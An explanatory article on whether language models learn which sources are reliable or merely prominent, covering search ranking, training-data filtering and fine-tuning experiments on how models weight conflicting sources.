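# Do language models learn which sources are reliable, or only which are prominent?

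## What is the difference between a reliable source and a prominent one?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, across a collection that includes much of the public web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The text they learn from has many sources. A source is whoever or whatever a statement comes from, such as a website, a newspaper, a government agency, a scientific journal, a social media account or a person. Sources contradict one another, and some are right much more often than others. When a model answers a question on which its sources disagree, it has to favor one answer. A chatbot that searches the web also has to choose which pages to use and cite. Models therefore give some sources more weight than others, whether or not their developers intended it.

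The weight a language model gives a source could depend on the source's reliability, meaning how often it is right, or on its prominence, meaning how visible it is. The two often go together, which causes most of the difficulty in this area of research.

### Reliability

A source's reliability is the probability that a claim it makes is true. If a weather site forecasts rain on 100 days and rain falls on 80 of them, its reliability for rain forecasts is 80%. The definition counts only what a source asserts, so a newspaper is not unreliable about a town it never mentions, and a site that makes only easy claims will score well.

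Reliability in this sense is a fact about the source, even if nobody knows it. Philosophers who model testimony often reserve the word "trust" for someone's estimate of that reliability. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn follow this usage in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020). They point out that we often cannot say how likely a statement is to be true, because we have no history with the source or know nothing about its relevant expertise.

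The second problem arises because reliability varies by subject. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, split reliability into expertise and trustworthiness. A carpenter knows about types of wood but probably cannot advise on neurosurgery, and a carpenter with surplus timber to sell may mislead a customer even about wood. According to the article *Perennial sources list*, Wikipedia's volunteer editors stopped treating Fox News as "generally reliable" on politics and science in July 2020 but did not change its standing on other topics. The editors also warn in their guidance, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, that otherwise high-quality sources may be unreliable on technical subjects far outside their usual field.

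A single score for a whole newspaper is therefore an average, and it can hide a lot of variation. Researchers mostly have to use such averages. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that Drugs.com should be trusted more about drugs than about films, but that nobody has reliability data by subject at scale.

### Prominence, reputation and credibility cues

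The usual measures of prominence are the number of other sites that link to a source, its web traffic, its social media followers and, for newspapers, circulation. For a language model, another measure is how often the source appears in the training text. Some early work on automatic fact-checking used traffic rank and PageRank (a score based on the links pointing to a page) as substitutes for reliability. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, object that such scores capture authority and popularity, not necessarily trustworthiness. Their counterexample is *The Onion*, a satirical news site with enormous traffic.

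Reputation is what others say about a source's quality. It may reflect reliability, if those people have checked the source, or prominence, if they have only heard of it often. A credibility cue is a surface feature that readers take as a sign of reliability, such as formal style, correct spelling or an official-sounding name. *Formalising prestige bias*, a paper on how people copy one another, defines "second-order" cues by how other people behave towards somebody, rather than by that person's own features. By this definition, signs of prominence such as links, traffic and followers are second-order, while credibility cues such as spelling and page design are features of the source itself.

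Readers combine several cues when they judge a source. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) analysed 43 sessions in which ordinary users and experts judged news sites, and identified eleven criteria. Content came first, followed by the site's political alignment and its writing style. Reputation and design were also among the eleven. B. J. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* sorts the credibility of websites by whether it comes from general assumptions (an address ending in .org), third-party endorsement (an award), first impressions (a professional look) or first-hand experience over time. An impostor can quickly copy a professional look, and only experience over time comes close to a track record.

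### A newspaper and a newsletter

Suppose a national newspaper is right on 90% of its claims overall, but on only 60% of its claims about one town's planning decisions, which it covers rarely and from a distance. A local newsletter with a few hundred readers is right on 95% of its claims about those decisions. The newspaper reports that the council rejected a block of flats, while the newsletter reports that the council approved it.

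On this subject, a reader who goes by reliability believes the newsletter, and one who goes by prominence believes the newspaper. Suppose that both publications cover the same 100 yes-or-no planning questions and that their errors are unrelated. On average, both are right on 57 and both are wrong on 2, so they agree on 59 questions, and on those it doesn't matter which one the reader believes. On the 41 where they disagree, the newsletter is right 38 times and the newspaper 3 times. A reader couldn't tell this from the newspaper's overall accuracy of 90%.

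Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of case.

| | Prominent source | Little-known source |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate on the subject** | *Large and accurate:* the newspaper on national politics. Following reliability: believe. Following prominence: believe. | *Small and accurate:* the newsletter on planning. Following reliability: believe. Following prominence: doubt. |
| **Inaccurate on the subject** | *Large and wrong:* the newspaper on planning. Following reliability: doubt. Following prominence: believe. | *Small and wrong:* an anonymous account that invents council votes. Following reliability: doubt. Following prominence: doubt. |

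Only sources that are small and accurate, or large and inaccurate, can show whether a model tracks accuracy or size. A model that tracks either one would trust large, accurate sources more than small, inaccurate ones.

The difference can be almost invisible in the results of an ordinary test. In a test of 1,000 questions, 20 might concern planning in our town, while both models rely on the newspaper for the other 980. The model that follows reliability gets about 19 of the planning questions right and the model that follows prominence gets about 12, so their total scores differ by only about 7 questions.

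A model can favour different sources on different subjects without having learned which are reliable. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached the names of different journals and conferences to research papers with equivalent content and asked language models to choose between them. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. This could reflect good judgement about expertise, but a model that had learned only which names appear near which topics could produce much the same pattern, because the journal is one of the most famous in medicine and rarely appears in computer vision.

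The link between a site's size and its accuracy is less clear than the example may suggest. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020) compared the browsing records of 6,890 Americans with reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. The correlation between a site's audience and its score was 0.03 when the study counted visitors and 0.05 when it counted page views, neither distinguishable from zero. NewsGuard scores journalistic standards, though, which is not quite the share of claims that are true. *SciLens* (2019) offers some evidence of a link, listing traffic rank among the features that best separate articles from outlets of high, medium and low scientific reputation. But that comparison rests on three outlets, and the low-reputation one, the *Daily Mail*, gets large scores for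 both popularity and reputation from *MediaRank* (2019), an automatic ranking of news sites. *MediaRank* also finds that its popularity and reputation scores correlate highly across news sites in general, which makes it harder to use reputation to separate accuracy from size.

Even if big sites are no more accurate than small ones, it is still hard to tell a model that has learned which sources are reliable from one that has learned only which are prominent. If the big sites are right on most questions, a model that follows them will be right on those questions too.

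A proper test has to deliberately include sources with every combination of popularity and reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues did this with 132 real news sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that one of the sites had given a certain figure, and measured how far the model's answer moved. The size of the movement correlated 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Both correlations are tiny, so the main finding is that the models barely responded to the source in this set-up. The researchers suspect that the small response came from models having learned to treat popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness.

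### Where a model meets its sources

A language model encounters sources at three points, and the weight it gives them need not be the same at each.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The procedure doesn't mark which sentences are true. Some statements appear with their source's name but many do not, and a site with a million pages supplies far more of the text than one with forty. At this stage, the model can learn about a source only from the source's own writing and from what other texts say about it.

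Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Often these are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested how such pairs affect source preferences in models that search for products, hotels and scholarly papers on a user's behalf. When one source's name usually accompanied the better item, the models learned to prefer that source. Balancing the pairs could weaken an existing preference. Khan and colleagues found markedly different source preferences in two models that share a pretrained base but had different later training, which hints that this also happens outside the laboratory.

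When a user asks something, a retrieval system fetches documents, usually by search, and places them in the model's input, often with names and web addresses attached. What the model learned earlier still affects how it treats them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of contradictory documents about invented people and places. The documents came from invented newspapers and social media accounts, so no model could have seen the sources before. All 13 leaned towards the newspaper with the higher circulation and the account with more followers. Models evidently have a general preference for larger sources, in addition to anything they remember about particular outlets. Song and colleagues found that missing details in a search result can bring out such preconceptions, and that supplying those details reduced the models' reliance on the source.

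There are good reasons to expect trust to differ between these points, so a result about one is only weak evidence about the others. A model may repeat a false statement from pretraining with no link to its source, even if it would treat the same statement as doubtful when shown the site's name. A newsletter founded last month does not appear in the training text, but a search can still find it. Fine-tuning might teach a model to cite official-looking pages without changing any of the information it has stored.

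### Prominence as a first guess

Relying on prominence can be reasonable. Often a source has no track record to consult, and then its visibility may be the best available evidence of its reliability.

The psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. The Germans could use what Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the recognition heuristic. When you recognise only one of two things, you infer that it ranks higher on whatever you are judging. The heuristic's validity is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives across all pairs with one recognised and one unrecognised item. A validity of 0.5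 is no better than a coin toss.

Judging by recognition works only if recognition correlates with the quality being judged. It plausibly does for the size of cities, since big cities get into the news. For the accuracy of sources, accuracy would have to lead to mentions and links, which would then have to lead to recognition. The first step fails if people link to things because they are funny or infuriating.

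*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on when people treat prominence as a sign of reliability. Its 269 participants took a quiz in groups and could copy one another's answers. Later in the quiz, they could look up how often each person had been copied earlier. They preferred to use that number when the earlier copying had been based on people's scores, but not when it had been based on random ID numbers. When they could look up the scores themselves, they preferred the scores.

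By that standard, prominence is a poor guide to choosing between established news sites. If audience size and reliability were both roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that the larger of two sites is more reliable about 51% of the time. Choosing the larger site may work better when the other is obscure. Bhadani and colleagues may have missed such cases, because they could include only sites that their panel visited and NewsGuard had rated.

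A first guess about a source's reliability should also change as evidence comes in, but for small sources this can go badly. A reader who can't check outcomes can only compare a source's claims with what they already believe. Merdes and colleagues analyse a model of this process by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the newsletter is truthful and a 30% chance that the council approved the flats. If a random answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, then a report that the council approved them should raise the reader's estimate for the approval to about 56%, but lower their estimate that the newsletter is truthful to about 38%. The newsletter loses trust for reporting something surprising, even if it is right. Confirming reports from independent sources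 would restore that trust, but few other sources cover one town's planning decisions.

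## Do search ranking and training-data selection reward accuracy or popularity?

People have to come across the newsletter before they can decide whether to believe it, and they find much of what they read online through search engines. A language model can learn from a page only if a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) has collected it and the model's developer has kept it. Search engines and developers therefore select pages before any model compares sources, and links have played a large part in that selection.

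### How PageRank works

Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank at Stanford University in 1996, and it became Google's first ranking algorithm. Imagine someone who surfs the web at random. At each step, they follow one of the links on the current page with probability d, and with probability 1 − d they jump to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time this surfer spends on it in the long run. For a web of N pages, the formula is:

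PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. Each page therefore divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is usually 0.85.

Take a web of four pages, in which A, B and D each link only to C, and C links only to A. Nobody links to B or D, so each of them gets just the random-jump share, 0.15/4 = 0.0375. The scores of the other two depend on each other:

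PR(C) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (PR(A) + 0.0375 + 0.0375)

PR(A) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × PR(C)

Solving the two equations gives about 0.480 for C and 0.445 for A. The real web produces far too many equations to solve this way, so a search engine starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly. In our example, C's score starts at 0.25, goes to 0.675, then 0.314, then 0.621, and eventually settles at 0.480.

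Page A has only one incoming link, but its score is almost 12 times B's because that link comes from C. PageRank calculates scores from links alone, so they would be the same whether C reported the council's decision wrongly and A reported it correctly, or the reverse. A link added to call a page false counts as much as a recommendation. PageRank can still favor accurate pages indirectly if accuracy attracts links, but even then a new page will score badly until people have had time to find it.

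### Scoring websites by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tested how closely links to a website correlate with its accuracy. They scored websites by the correctness of the facts on them. By "accuracy" they essentially mean reliability.

Sixteen extraction programs went through more than 2 billion pages and produced 2.8 billion three-part statements, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). To find out which sites were accurate, the researchers needed to know which statements were true, but their main evidence for that was the sites themselves. They therefore estimated the two in turn. By default, they first assumed every site was right 80% of the time and used this to estimate how likely each statement was to be true. They then reset each site's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeated both steps until the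 estimates settled.

The method is in effect a weighted vote on each fact, with more weight for more accurate sites. The model assumes that a site with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and each of n possible false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Each site that states a value therefore multiplies the odds of that value against any other single value by nA/(1 − A). With n = 10, the number Dong and colleagues used, a site that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 190, and a site that is right half the time multiplies them by 10. The more accurate site therefore outweighs two of the less accurate ones, which together multiply the odds by 100, but not three, which multiply them by 1,000.

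This method works only if sites make their mistakes independently. If a hundred sites copy one mistaken page, it counts a hundred votes for the mistake. Dong and colleagues knew this, but detecting copies across billions of pages was still an open problem.

They made more progress with extraction errors, which are far more common than errors on the pages. In their illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce twelve American readings and twelve Kenyan ones. The full model also estimates the quality of each program, so that a site doesn't lose credit because a program misread it.

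The estimates also improved when the researchers used Freebase, a large public database of facts, to set the starting values instead of using 80% for all of them. The squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since more than half of the test labels also came from Freebase.

Dong and colleagues compared their accuracy scores with PageRank on 2,000 randomly chosen websites and described the two as "almost orthogonal", meaning that one is almost no help in predicting the other. They then drew 100 random sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and checked ten statements from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, meaning that at least nine of the ten statements were correct and that the statements were relevant to the site's subject and not trivial. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also looked at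 15 popular gossip sites, of which 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank and all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

This is fairly direct evidence that links are a poor guide to accuracy, and it fits with Bhadani and colleagues' finding of a near-zero correlation between news sites' audience size and their NewsGuard scores. But the method extracts only simple database facts, such as nationalities and dates of birth, and a site that gets these right may still be wrong about vaccines. The method also works less well for small sources. About three quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five statements, and the researchers had enough to score only 5.6 million of the 26 million websites. Even if they pooled each site's pages, our newsletter, with its few pages about planning decisions, might still get no score.

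They proposed the score as a signal to use alongside PageRank. Search engines already combine many signals, including how well a page's words match the query, and these signals can fail for reasons that have little to do with popularity. Bradshaw (2019), in *Disinformation optimised*, recalls that in December 2016 Google's first result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi website that denied it. A plausible explanation is that few reputable pages used the deniers' wording. The site's popularity is unlikely to explain its rank.

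### Does search favour sites that are already popular?

Even if ranking by links starts out as a reasonable guess about quality, it could keep the same pages at the top, because people find those pages in the results and some then link to them. The political scientist Matthew Hindman and two co-authors called this "Googlearchy", the rule of the most heavily linked. According to *Does the Web Democratize Politics?*, a Berkman Klein Center note on Hindman's early research, the vast majority of sites link to only a handful of others, so a few "market leaders" dominate political discussion online. In *The Myth of Digital Democracy*, Hindman later followed the links among nearly three million pages and argued that Google and Yahoo funnel readers to popular outlets.

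Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, expected to confirm that search engines concentrate visits on already popular pages, but found the opposite. They first predicted how many more visits a page would get than another with a tenth as many incoming links. If people only followed links, it would get about ten times as many. If people only used search engines, and every search ranked the whole web by PageRank, it would get about 60 times as many, because higher-ranked results get far more clicks. In a log of 7 million queries to the search engine AltaVista, clicks were inversely proportional to rank raised to the power 1.63.

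The researchers then estimated links and traffic for 28,164 websites. Sites with ten times as many links had less than ten times as many visits. Both predictions were wrong, and the one for search was further off.

Their explanation is that a search returns only the pages that match the query. If every query returned all the pages in an index of a million, in order of PageRank, the first would get about 6 billion times as many clicks as the last. If a query matches only ten pages, the first gets about 43 times as many clicks as the tenth, and all ten may be obscure compared with the rest of the web. Somebody who searches for the name of our disputed block of flats might get a dozen results, with the newsletter near the top. The researchers simulated 4.5 million queries, varying the number of matching pages as it varies for real queries, and the simulation reproduced the traffic they had observed.

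"Egalitarian" here means only that visits were less concentrated than links, which were themselves very concentrated. The traffic data covered all visits by users of one browser toolbar, whether or not they came through search, so the claim that search caused this difference depends on the simulation. Hindman could be right about politics, where many people type the same broad queries, while Fortunato and colleagues are right about narrow queries. Sending more readers to obscure pages improves accuracy only if those pages are accurate, which neither side measured.

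Later evidence on news is also mixed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) supports Hindman's side. *Do Search Engines Increase Concentration in Media Markets?* (2023) studied how nine changes Google made to its ranking between 2018 and 2020 affected 606 news outlets in 15 European countries. The three largest changes reduced market concentration by 1%, and the other six cancelled that out.

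In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 226 Americans and found that visits after using a chatbot were spread over more sites than visits after a search. The sample is small, and most participants came through Facebook advertisements. Even among the chatbot users, only about 8% of browsing sessions included a chatbot.

Small publishers are still losing search traffic. Press Gazette reports figures from the traffic-measurement company Chartbeat for a period it gives as 2025. Sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their search traffic, while sites with more than 100,000 lost 22%. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that total page views across all publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025. Larger publishers seem better able to replace the lost visits. These findings are compatible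 with those of Gholami and colleagues. A chatbot may spread its few referrals widely and still leave small sites with fewer readers, because many people read the answer without visiting the sources. None of these figures are broken down by the accuracy of the sites.

### Which pages get into the training data

Many developers begin with archives from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been crawling the web since 2011. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, cited on Common Crawl's blog, found that 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of these archives. Common Crawl's archives supplied over 80% of the training tokens (the pieces into which text is split) for OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3.

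No crawler can download the whole web, so it has to prioritize. Since 2017, according to Search Engine Journal, Common Crawl has done this with a measure called harmonic centrality. To calculate it for a page, you count the clicks needed to reach it from every other page, divide 1 by each of these numbers and add up the results. In the web of four pages, C is one click away from each of the others, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A is one click from C and two clicks from B and D, so it scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. B and D score 0, because no links lead to them. Common Crawl publishes these rankings for whole websites, along with PageRank for comparison. The two measures rank our four pages in the same order, and neither depends on the pages' content.

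According to the blog post, specialists in search optimisation infer from this that if the crawler visits central sites more often, those sites will appear in more of the monthly archives and so make up more of the text that models learn from. This is plausible but not established. On its statistics page, Common Crawl warns that "highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented" in its page counts, because the crawler tries not to overload servers and obeys site owners who ask it to stay away. Repeated captures of the same page also add nothing if the developer deletes duplicates before training. The effect of links is probably clearest for sites that hardly anyone links to, which may not get into the archives at all.

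### Reddit votes and Wikipedia

Much of what a web crawler collects is useless for training, including privacy policies, menus and pornography, so developers filter it. Some have filtered by popularity. For GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

OpenAI didn't release that collection, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) analysed OpenWebText, an open copy made by the same method. It draws on 311,000 domains, and 1% of them supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* are the largest sources, with about 1.5% each. Reuters supplied 79,000 documents and the *Daily Mail* 58,000. The *Daily Mail*, which *SciLens* used as its example of an outlet with a low scientific reputation, is among the ten largest sources.

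An upvote shows that somebody liked a link or wanted others to see it. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29, so the votes also reflect the interests of a particular group. Gururangan and colleagues note that material that spreads widely online tends to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. Filtering by upvotes probably kept out a lot of junk, because people rarely recommend spam. But it could separate a careful newspaper from a careless one only if Reddit's users did so when they voted.

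Wikipedia is one of the most prominent sites on the web, and developers have used it in nearly every large training collection. Gururangan and colleagues attribute this to its size, permissive licence and broad coverage, none of which measures accuracy. They also point out that relatively few people write most of it, and that it covers rural areas less fully than cities. But Wikipedia's editors do debate which sources are reliable, and they keep the list of verdicts used in the earlier discussion of Fox News, so a developer who includes Wikipedia for convenience also gets some of that checking.

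### Filters that learn what good text looks like

To filter training data for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier on two sets of text. The first was text that OpenAI took to be good, from Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, and the second was a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier learned which words and short phrases were more common in the first set, then scored new pages by how closely they resembled it.

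Nobody labelled any page as true or false. Pages that Reddit users had liked served as examples of good text and pages in the random sample served as examples of bad text, regardless of their accuracy. Wikipedia was training material and also helped to set the standard for everything else.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. Their version correctly classified which collection a text came from about 92% of the time. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they cover similar topics across the country, and the researchers could match each school to official data on its area.

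Newspapers from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, got higher scores. Each effect was modest after controlling for the others. Going from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one raised the average score by about 7 percentage points, and doubling local house prices raised it by 1 point. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

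Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Each doubling of an article's length added about 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5. A short, chatty report on a town's planning meeting would probably score low, however accurate it was.

The researchers also tested whether the scores followed factual reliability by comparing the scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated high for factual reporting with those of 7,700 articles from outlets rated low. They found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.085). A small sample is unlikely to explain this result. If the test included all of these articles, the shares of the two groups that passed would differ by only about 2 percentage points, whatever cut-off score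 a developer chose. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from the low-rated outlets were surely correct, but a filter that responded strongly to accuracy should still have separated the groups.

The filter was little better at measuring the quality of writing. Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The scores depended far more on which question the student answered. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored much higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, perhaps because the second question invites personal stories.

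This filter rewards a credibility cue, giving high scores to text that sounds like an encyclopedia or a national newspaper, whoever wrote it. Unlike with PageRank or a count of upvotes, a little-known site can pass by adopting the right style. So can an unreliable one, and many articles from the low-rated outlets got high scores. Popularity has an indirect influence, because pages that were popular on Reddit helped to define the style.

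These results apply to one filter, which OpenAI described in 2020. Gururangan and colleagues doubted that the other methods already in use when they wrote came any closer to measuring accuracy. Some of the simpler filters gave more weight to features such as a document's length than to whether it was factual. Others deleted every page containing a word from a banned list, which removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups.

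A developer could in principle filter by accuracy, using scores like those of Dong and colleagues. This would catch the gossip sites and favour obscure sites with good data over famous ones with bad data. It would help the newsletter less, because a database could confirm its reports only if it already recorded the council's decisions.

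## Can training teach a model which sources are right?

Even if nobody filters the training text for accuracy, a model might learn which sources are right, because true statements often help to predict other text. Suppose a newsletter reports that the council approved a block of flats, a newspaper reports that it didn't, and other pages later describe the people who live there. A model that absorbed the newsletter's report will predict those pages slightly better than one that absorbed the newspaper's. After many such cases, a model could in principle learn to absorb more from the newsletter. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested parts of this idea with artificial data, so they could decide which source was right.

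### Two news outlets and 60 chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the fine-tuning data, two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described the same 60 invented chatbots but disagreed about what each one did. For example, one outlet might report that a chatbot answers in German, and the other that it gives a country's calling code.

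For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source attached, each of which matched one outlet or the other. These served as the correct answers, so the model could learn from them how often each outlet was right, although no text stated this. For the other 20 chatbots, the data included only the two conflicting reports, and the researchers asked the model what those chatbots did. They repeated the fine-tuning five times at each of four levels of reliability.

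| How often TechNews matched the answer key | How often the model sided with TechNews on the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the 50% row, neither outlet was more reliable, so the 60% there is the baseline. It may differ from 50% by chance, since there were so few test chatbots, or because the model favoured a technology outlet on a question about technology. In the other rows, the model clearly followed the more reliable outlet. If TechNews is right 75% of the time and a reader knows nothing else about a chatbot, the best policy is to side with TechNews every time, and GPT-3 nearly did. Prominence can't explain this, because both outlets described every chatbot.

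The task was easy, though, since the model only had to repeat the better outlet's description. Berglund and colleagues also tried asking it to behave as that outlet described, but their early results were inconclusive. The experiment also doesn't show when the preference took effect. The model may have learned less from BusinessNews during training, or it may have learned both reports equally well and picked one when it answered.

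### Does a source's record affect later learning?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned models in two stages. A model could learn how reliable a source was in the first stage, then saw new claims from that source in the second. Their main model was Pythia, from 2023, with 2.8 billion parameters, and their data covered 4,000 famous people. They gave each person a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote "definitions" linking the two. Each definition consists of a tag, the alias and the person's name, in that order. The tag is a random six-character string that represents the source. It had no meaning before the experiment, so any effect it has must come from the fine-tuning.

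In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them, all as separate documents. A "good" tag appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers, and a "bad" tag only on definitions that disagreed. For example, if a definition with the good tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If a definition with the bad tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers might place abc in the UK.

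In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people. No questions or answers came with them, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was right. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every definition were correct. A model that ignored the tags would have scored equally well on definitions with either tag.

Pythia scored better on the aliases with the good tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that it "internalised" those definitions more, meaning that it treated them as true when answering related questions. The gap was small for questions about people's lives, such as their occupation or nationality, and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Yet the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had memorised the bad-tag definitions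 but used them less.

The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, usually requires an algorithm designed for it, but here ordinary training was enough. They found the same effect with questions about books and films, with other language models such as Llama 2, and with an image-recognition network.

The effect grew stronger as the tags became more consistent. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag 5%, the tag outweighed the evidence about individual aliases, and the model internalised wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct definitions with the bad one. A reader makes a similar mistake by believing the national newspaper about the flats because it is usually right about other things.

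Word order mattered too, partly because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The effect appeared consistently only when the person's name came last. When the tag came after both the alias and the name, the effect disappeared for direct questions about names and weakened for the other questions. News stories often name the source after the claim, which may make it harder for a model to connect the two.

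Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This is unsurprising, since a very small model may not have stored enough facts about Socrates for the answers to conflict with them. Today's leading models have far more than 1 billion parameters.

The researchers also included some second-stage definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the good tag. So on those questions, the first stage had taught the model to make less use of a bad source, but not to prefer a good source to an unknown one. The researchers could not explain this result. When they trained a model on the data from both stages at once, it did better on the definitions with the good tag.

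### Two possible explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two explanations, which could both be true. The first, gradient alignment, concerns what happens while the model learns. A gradient records how the error on an example changes as each parameter changes, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias. If training takes a small step of size η on the definition, the error on the question changes by approximately:

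−η × (g_D · g_Q)

The product g_D · g_Q is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning the definition also improves the answer. If the product is close to zero, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering the question.

On this account, the first stage changes the model's parameters so that good-tag definitions are better aligned with their questions than bad-tag definitions are. The researchers found this difference when they measured alignment on second-stage examples before the model had trained on any of them.

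The cause of the alignment is less clear. Models usually train on small batches of examples, and earlier research suggests that this favours parameters at which the gradients of different examples agree. If so, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and it effectively vanished when a batch contained nearly all the data. But this test is inconclusive, because the model also got worse at everything else.

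The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model favors good-tag definitions when it answers. It may store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and learn in the first stage to look up the good-tag ones because those helped. New definitions with the good tag would then be easier to retrieve. The simplest version of this, in which the model checks the tag as it answers, is probably wrong. With the usual word order, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could not identify which tag an alias had come with.

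### A marker for facts that recur

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, seem to offer stronger evidence. They conclude that models could detect for themselves which sites are rich in high-quality knowledge if every page in the training text began with its site's name. Whether this means the models learn which sources are reliable depends on what "high-quality" meant in their experiment.

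Researchers trained models similar to GPT-2, which dates from 2019, from scratch on short biographies of invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then calculated how many bits of this information the models had stored. When the training text contained only these biographies and each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about one bit per parameter.

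Next, they made these "useful" biographies one eighth of the text and filled the rest with what they called junk. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the amount of useful information the models stored fell by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, it fell by only a factor of 2. A model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk, as few as 5 million with junk, and about 50 million with junk and the marker.

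The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, which the researchers generated in the same way as the useful ones, so it was no less true. But each useful fact appeared 100 times, while a junk fact appeared about once, if at all. Junk that repeatedly described only 1,000 people did no harm. The damage therefore came from facts that rarely recurred, and the marker helped the models separate these from facts that recurred often.

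This makes the marker a signal of repetition, which is closer to prominence than to reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also note that usefulness depends on frequency in this experiment, but on consistency with other data in theirs. A site full of false claims that recur 100 times would presumably have benefited from the marker just as much, although Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this. A model might treat the newsletter's reports on planning decisions much like junk, because few other pages repeat them.

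### Putting web addresses into the training text

Developers could quite easily add site names to real training text, because web crawls record each page's address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document began with its site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the models trained on text without site names, so that they would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

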